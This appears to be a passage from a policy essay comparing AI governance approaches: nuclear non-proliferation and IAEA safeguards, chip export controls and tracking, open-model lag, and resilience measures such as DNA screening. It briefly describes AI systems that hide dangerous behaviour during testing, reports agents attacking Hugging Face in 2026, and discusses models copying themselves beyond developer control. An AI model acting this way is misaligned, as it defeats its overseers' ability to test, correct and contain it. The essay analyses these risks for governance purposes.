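For airliners, q is practically zero. If q were 1 per cent and n were 100, the chance would be about 37 per cent. Hendrycks (2023) concludes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that society should plan for AI disasters in advance, as it should have done for pandemics, because if it waits it may be too late to react.

One reply is that the lessons can also come from near misses. Most of the 2026 incidents did little damage, yet they exposed weak sandboxes, slow responses and ignored alarms. METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies. If 90 of the 100 lessons can come from near misses, only ten serious accidents are needed, and the chance of surviving all ten rises to about 90 per cent.

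Learning from near misses depends on somebody acting on them, and in Washington more than 15,000 were not enough to prompt action. It also depends on small failures having the same causes as large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, after the company had taken a declining rate of minor injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. The injury rate covered hazards such as falls and was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

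Some AI disasters might give no warning of this kind. A model that behaved well until it had the means to resist control would make no earlier failed attempts to learn from, and a terrorist who used a model to make a contagious virus might succeed the first time. Aircraft makers learn how strong a wing is before the aircraft carries passengers, by bending one in a test hall, sometimes until it breaks. Developers can likewise try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed environment, but a model, unlike a wing, might recognise the test and behave differently.

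## Nuclear non-proliferation and the alternative of resilience

Non-proliferation means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. The great powers tried to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons because no government wanted to learn about nuclear war the way airlines learned to fly safely, from hundreds of crashes. Some AI developers and researchers want a version of non-proliferation for the most capable models. Critics reply that software will spread whatever governments do. They would rather build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source.

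### The bargain of 1968

In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The magazine Asterisk lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many others to follow as the weapons became cheaper. The United States and the Soviet Union both disliked this prospect, and despite the Cold War they cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

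The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and a member may leave on three months' notice.

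Countries that export nuclear technology also coordinate their rules. They keep a "trigger list" of materials and equipment, such as reactors and parts for enrichment plants, and sell these items to countries without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can track the nuclear material.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Much of their work resembles an audit. The operator of a plant declares what it holds, and inspectors check the books against the material itself:

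missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors weigh containers, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. They also look for tricks, such as dummy fuel rods or material that a government has borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection.

Two numbers, the significant quantity and the conversion time, determine how closely the IAEA inspects nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn that material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready.

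| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Inspectors aim to detect a diversion before the material is in a bomb, so they visit more often where conversion would be quick. They have traditionally checked separated plutonium about once a month, spent fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. A monthly check may still come too late for plutonium metal. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American think tank, the advisers who proposed the numerical goals in 1977 described them as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements.

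Inspectors don't need to examine everything. Suppose that a store holds 200 fuel rods and the government has replaced eight with dummies. If inspectors test 50 rods at random, the chance that they find at least one dummy is about

1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 90%

The method is weaker in plants that handle material in bulk. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the error can be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors then have to rely on cameras and seals to detect diversions that the measurements could miss.

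### Who cheated and who left

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than McNamara feared. Of the eight on his list, China and Israel had the bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970. India, which refused to sign, tested a bomb in 1974. South Africa built six and dismantled them before it joined in 1991. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany joined and never built any. The treaty doesn't fully explain why fewer countries built weapons than McNamara feared, since Germany and Japan also had American protection, and his forecast may have been too high.

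Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and the world learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's records of Iraq's nuclear material had been correct but incomplete. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it give inspectors more information and wider access, so that they can also look for undeclared material.

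Chatham House's judgement is generous. Intelligence services or dissidents, not routine inspections, first exposed the secret programmes of Libya and Iran and the reactor Syria was building. North Korea was a different kind of failure, because detection did not stop the programme. Inspectors found in 1992 that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

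In 2023, Chatham House could still describe Iran as a partial success. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, roughly ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the material was. Inspectors can warn of a problem, but other countries have to decide how to respond.

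The non-proliferation system works as well as it does because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope. A country needs thousands of centrifuges to concentrate it, or a reactor and a chemical plant to make plutonium. Either route takes years, costs a great deal and is difficult to hide. In Bostrom's imagined world of "easy nukes", anyone could make a bomb from household materials, so the IAEA would have no scarce material to track.

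### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might need an international agency like the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a model. Belfield's plan for domestic licensing also includes an international agency and a non-proliferation treaty for AI.

Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* relays a report by The Information that Altman described three futures to his staff in October 2026. In the first, which he still appeared to support, an international agency would inspect the strongest systems. In the second, the leading developers would share a laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. In the third, which he called terrible, one company would get so far ahead that it could disable everyone else's chips.

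The body that 400 scientists called for that month would also be international. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says they want new frontier models to start out disconnected from outside networks. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue systems.

Governments have agreed to much more modest measures. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks should also share good practice in testing advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. He said that in November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in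 military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this, and that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

These arrangements are more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than like the IAEA. A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't let either side check what the other is building.

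### Chips in place of uranium

Most proposals for an AI inspectorate focus on counting the advanced chips that train and run models, because people can copy the models themselves too easily for inspectors to count them. The supply chain for these chips is narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

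We can work out a rough equivalent of the significant quantity. Belfield's initial threshold for regulating a training run is 10^26 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, which comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. The number of chips for a three-month run is therefore

10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

Inspectors could probably detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small sample. If a country bought a million controlled chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them, a random check of 100 would find at least one missing about 96 per cent of the time. Breakage and other innocent causes would account for some missing chips, so inspectors would need to tolerate a few, as they tolerate measurement error with plutonium.

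The IAEA has kept its threshold at 8 kg of plutonium since the 1970s because the physics does not change, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds a year, the number of chips required would drop from 32,000 to about 1,200 after three years, and the same check of 100 chips would find a gap only 11 per cent of the time. Each newer chip also does more computation. Inspectors would have to revise their threshold constantly and check more chips every year.

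### Export controls at the end of 2026

For now, the controls on chips are mostly American export rules. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and has allowed sales of the older H200 case by case. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented others in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies did much of this renting, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

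Congress was close to going further in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
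| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and extend American controls to foreign suppliers |

None of the three was yet law. Even if all of them pass, they will differ from the non-proliferation treaty by offering China nothing for complying. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly because they got reactors and fuel in exchange. A chip treaty could similarly offer advanced chips to any country that lets inspectors see how it uses them, but current American policy aims to keep China behind. China therefore has a strong incentive to develop its own supply. The rules also depend on one government's changing priorities, as the H200 sales showed.

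### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways to check a chip's location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chip itself.

The last of these relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make a chip in Beijing seem close to a server in Amsterdam, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. This method only places the chip within a circle on a map, but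 that is enough to show that the chip is not in China if the server is far enough from China's borders.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's own staff had privately assured him they could do it. Nothing in writing confirms his account, but the company's later conduct supports it. At the end of November, under pressure from Congress over how its chips had reached China, Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign cloud providers use its software to verify which chips they hold and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips.

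Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out a weakness in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It refers to "periodic" audits, but an owner who knows when an auditor is coming can borrow chips or move them back in time. Rehman has no legal training, but the comparison with nuclear practice is correct, since the IAEA uses random, short-notice inspections to prevent this kind of evasion. This version of the bill also gives officials up to a year after the act passes to impose the requirement.

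An inspector needs to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is, because a chip in an approved data centre may be predicting the weather or training a dangerous model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. An inspector could then take some chips and check whether their snapshots match the training runs that the owner has declared. This would be the closest equivalent of an IAEA audit, but it remains a research proposal. A country would also need to trust that the inspector's equipment would not be used to steal its models.

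### Checking the customer

Nuclear exporters ask who a buyer is and what the goods are for. Chip companies now do some of this. Nvidia says it will visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there. The same questions apply to customers who rent computing power, because they can train a model without owning a chip. A Commerce Department rule from November takes a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department clear authority over such rentals.

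Developers can also vet the people who use their models. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could find flaws in their own software first. This is a sensible compromise for abilities that help both attackers and defenders, because developers can verify the identity of a power company's security team but not that of an anonymous account.

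Customer verification works only while the developer controls access to the model. Someone can steal a verified customer's password, and anyone can download a model with public weights without being verified. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House scheme that reviews frontier models for cyber risk reportedly excludes open models.

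### The case against the nuclear model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, give three reasons to reject the comparison. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, most of them commercial. Governments can't withhold any input to AI the way they can withhold enriched uranium. And AI's value to a country rises gradually as the technology improves, whereas even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position.

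Horowitz and Kahn regard the nuclear regime as in effect an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain. For AI, chips come closest to meeting this condition, but they can be smuggled, China can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Export controls also give the excluded country a reason to find substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that such controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

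Their point about gradual value holds for economic and military strength in general, but less so for particular dangers. A model that gets a novice nine-tenths of the way to a working pathogen may cause no deaths, while a slightly better one may cause millions. They also wrote in June 2025 that it was uncertain whether AI helping unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction was a real or merely hypothetical danger. Evidence about biological weapons is still limited, but the evidence about hacking has changed a great deal since then. The UK's AISI reported that two models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

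In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton add an argument about liberty. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not object to the whole non-proliferation programme. They rank voluntary tests before release low on this scale and consider export controls on chips a modest step.

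They worry that restrictions would keep expanding. Since open models follow closely behind closed ones, a government serious about non-proliferation would have to restrict open weights, then perhaps online access to capable models, and finally what researchers may publish. It would have to do the same for the next powerful technology. They recall that in the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

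The encryption story shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology, but the potential harm was limited. Encryption might have hidden a conspiracy from the police, but it could not have started a pandemic. Restrictions also do not always lead to further restrictions. Most countries have controlled explosives for a century without controlling chemistry textbooks. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that supporters of non-proliferation should say where they would stop. Requiring a handful of companies to hold a licence is much less intrusive than banning people from downloading a file, which the police could enforce only by monitoring people's own computers.

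### What four months can buy

Much of this dispute depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI, using a score that combines many capability tests, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Estimates of the lag in cyber ability are somewhat higher.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
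|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level that open models have now. The gap looks wider on Epoch's scores, where it averages eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The two measures can differ because frontier models improve in jumps. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise found that GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

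Nobody knows how much of the lag results from chip controls. Chinese developers might have caught up without them, or might have fallen behind anyway for lack of money or experience. Whatever its cause, the lag gives defenders a head start whenever a new ability appears. The value of that head start depends on how fast they can use it.

Suppose that a closed model finds a flaw in some widely used software on the day of its release, and the maker issues a repair at once. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the repair every h months, the share still vulnerable after T months is

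2^(−T/h)

For a web browser that updates itself, h may be about a week, so almost no vulnerable copies are left after four months. For hospital equipment that staff must take out of service to update, h may be six months, so 63 per cent of the machines are still vulnerable after four months, when an open model catches up. Even a seven-month lag would leave 45 per cent vulnerable. A short delay therefore helps organisations that are already well defended a lot, but does rather little for the weakest.

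Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and wrote working attacks for six releases, for about 1,000 dollars each. Software makers will have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

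Four months is very short for biological threats. The first COVID-19 vaccines set a record by receiving emergency approval about 11 months after the virus's genome was published.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails everywhere at once. Resilience spreads defences across society, and they work against human hackers and natural viruses as well as AI systems.

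Advocates of resilience take the internet as their main precedent. In its early years, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws (bug bounties) and by improving their browsers, operating systems and methods of delivering patches. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. Programs that find flaws automatically became far better at it than any unaided person and stayed freely available, but they helped defenders most because defenders had better access to their own code.

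Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition was painful and that AI could upset the balance again. Their proposals focus on those least able to protect themselves, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. They want AI-assisted security tests for these organisations, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products.

In biology, advocates of resilience would put barriers between information and a finished weapon. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. One obvious place to intervene is the purchase of synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online. Companies can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to order any sequence that matches. The need for screening was clear by 2018, when Canadian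 researchers described rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had bought by mail for about $100,000.

Screening DNA orders has gaps. It is voluntary for many companies, so a buyer can look for one that does not screen. A buyer can also split an order between companies, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the laboratory. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and existing screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The update is a good example of resilience, although an attacker needs only one of the remaining 3 per cent.

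DNA screening also has features of both programmes. It restricts people before any harm has occurred and burdens companies that have harmed nobody, which are two of Kapoor and Narayanan's own marks of an extraordinary intervention. In effect, it is non-proliferation applied to DNA instead of AI models. It is probably less intrusive, because few people order DNA and nearly everyone uses software. Some AI developers support it too. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress for a system to track synthetic DNA, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*.

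### Why governments neglect it

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have neglected resilience, even though it could help against many threats, because it requires so many people to act. In the United States, Congress must pass laws and provide money, agencies must work together, and somebody must get advice and tools to thousands of hospitals and town councils. Opponents have a chance to block the effort at each step. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and voters may like seeing the burden fall on the companies that created the risk.

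This account is plausible, and it suggests another reason. A hospital that replaces its old computers pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to patients and to other organisations that an attacker might have reached through it. Hospitals therefore spend too little on replacing them, just as AI developers spend too little on safety when outsiders bear most of the harm.

The explanation also weakens the proposal, because if American government is too slow to protect hospitals, telling it to do so will not make them safe within four months. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments that neglect resilience will eventually have to take emergency measures that cost more and achieve less.

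### When repair is too slow

Supporters of controls can accept most of this and still argue for delay. Chips remain scarce, though less so than plutonium, and they limit both who can train a model and how widely people can use it. Someone who steals a frontier model but has only a few dozen chips can run a few agents rather than a hundred thousand. A temporary control can still be useful if defenders use the time. For example, hospitals could get the strongest defensive tools months before criminals have anything similar.

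Without resilience, however, defenders might waste the delay. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, a longer period than Epoch's estimate of the open-model lag, but many owners had not installed it.

Open models also help defenders, so restricting them could weaken defences. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the same systems could fend off millions more attacks. Henry Papadatos, who studies AI risk, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

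Slow responses are more dangerous when a harm multiplies. Suppose the cases of an engineered virus double every three days, and a vaccine is ready in 100 days, much faster than any so far. A single case would double 33 times in that period, and 2^33 is more than eight billion, so everyone would be infected before the vaccine was ready. If better ventilation, masks and early detection stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be only ten doublings, and about 1,000 cases. Resilience can therefore be very effective against such a virus if the measures that slow it are in place beforehand. If they begin only after the outbreak, they would come too late, and it would be very valuable to keep the instructions for making the virus from spreading, even for a few months.

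AI systems that act by themselves present a different difficulty for both resilience and non-proliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about people who misuse AI, and its examples assume that a defender can study an attack, repair the flaw and move on. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 did not stop its agents for long. Non-proliferation measures such as export controls and customer checks keep a capability away from those who don't have it, so they don't address failures at a company that already does. They would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because the models were running on their developer's own computers with its permission.

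Knowing who uses large computing clusters could matter more after a model has copied itself out of its developer's control. The model would need chips to run on, and if the owner of every large cluster knew its customers, investigators could use that information to search for it. A small model on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.
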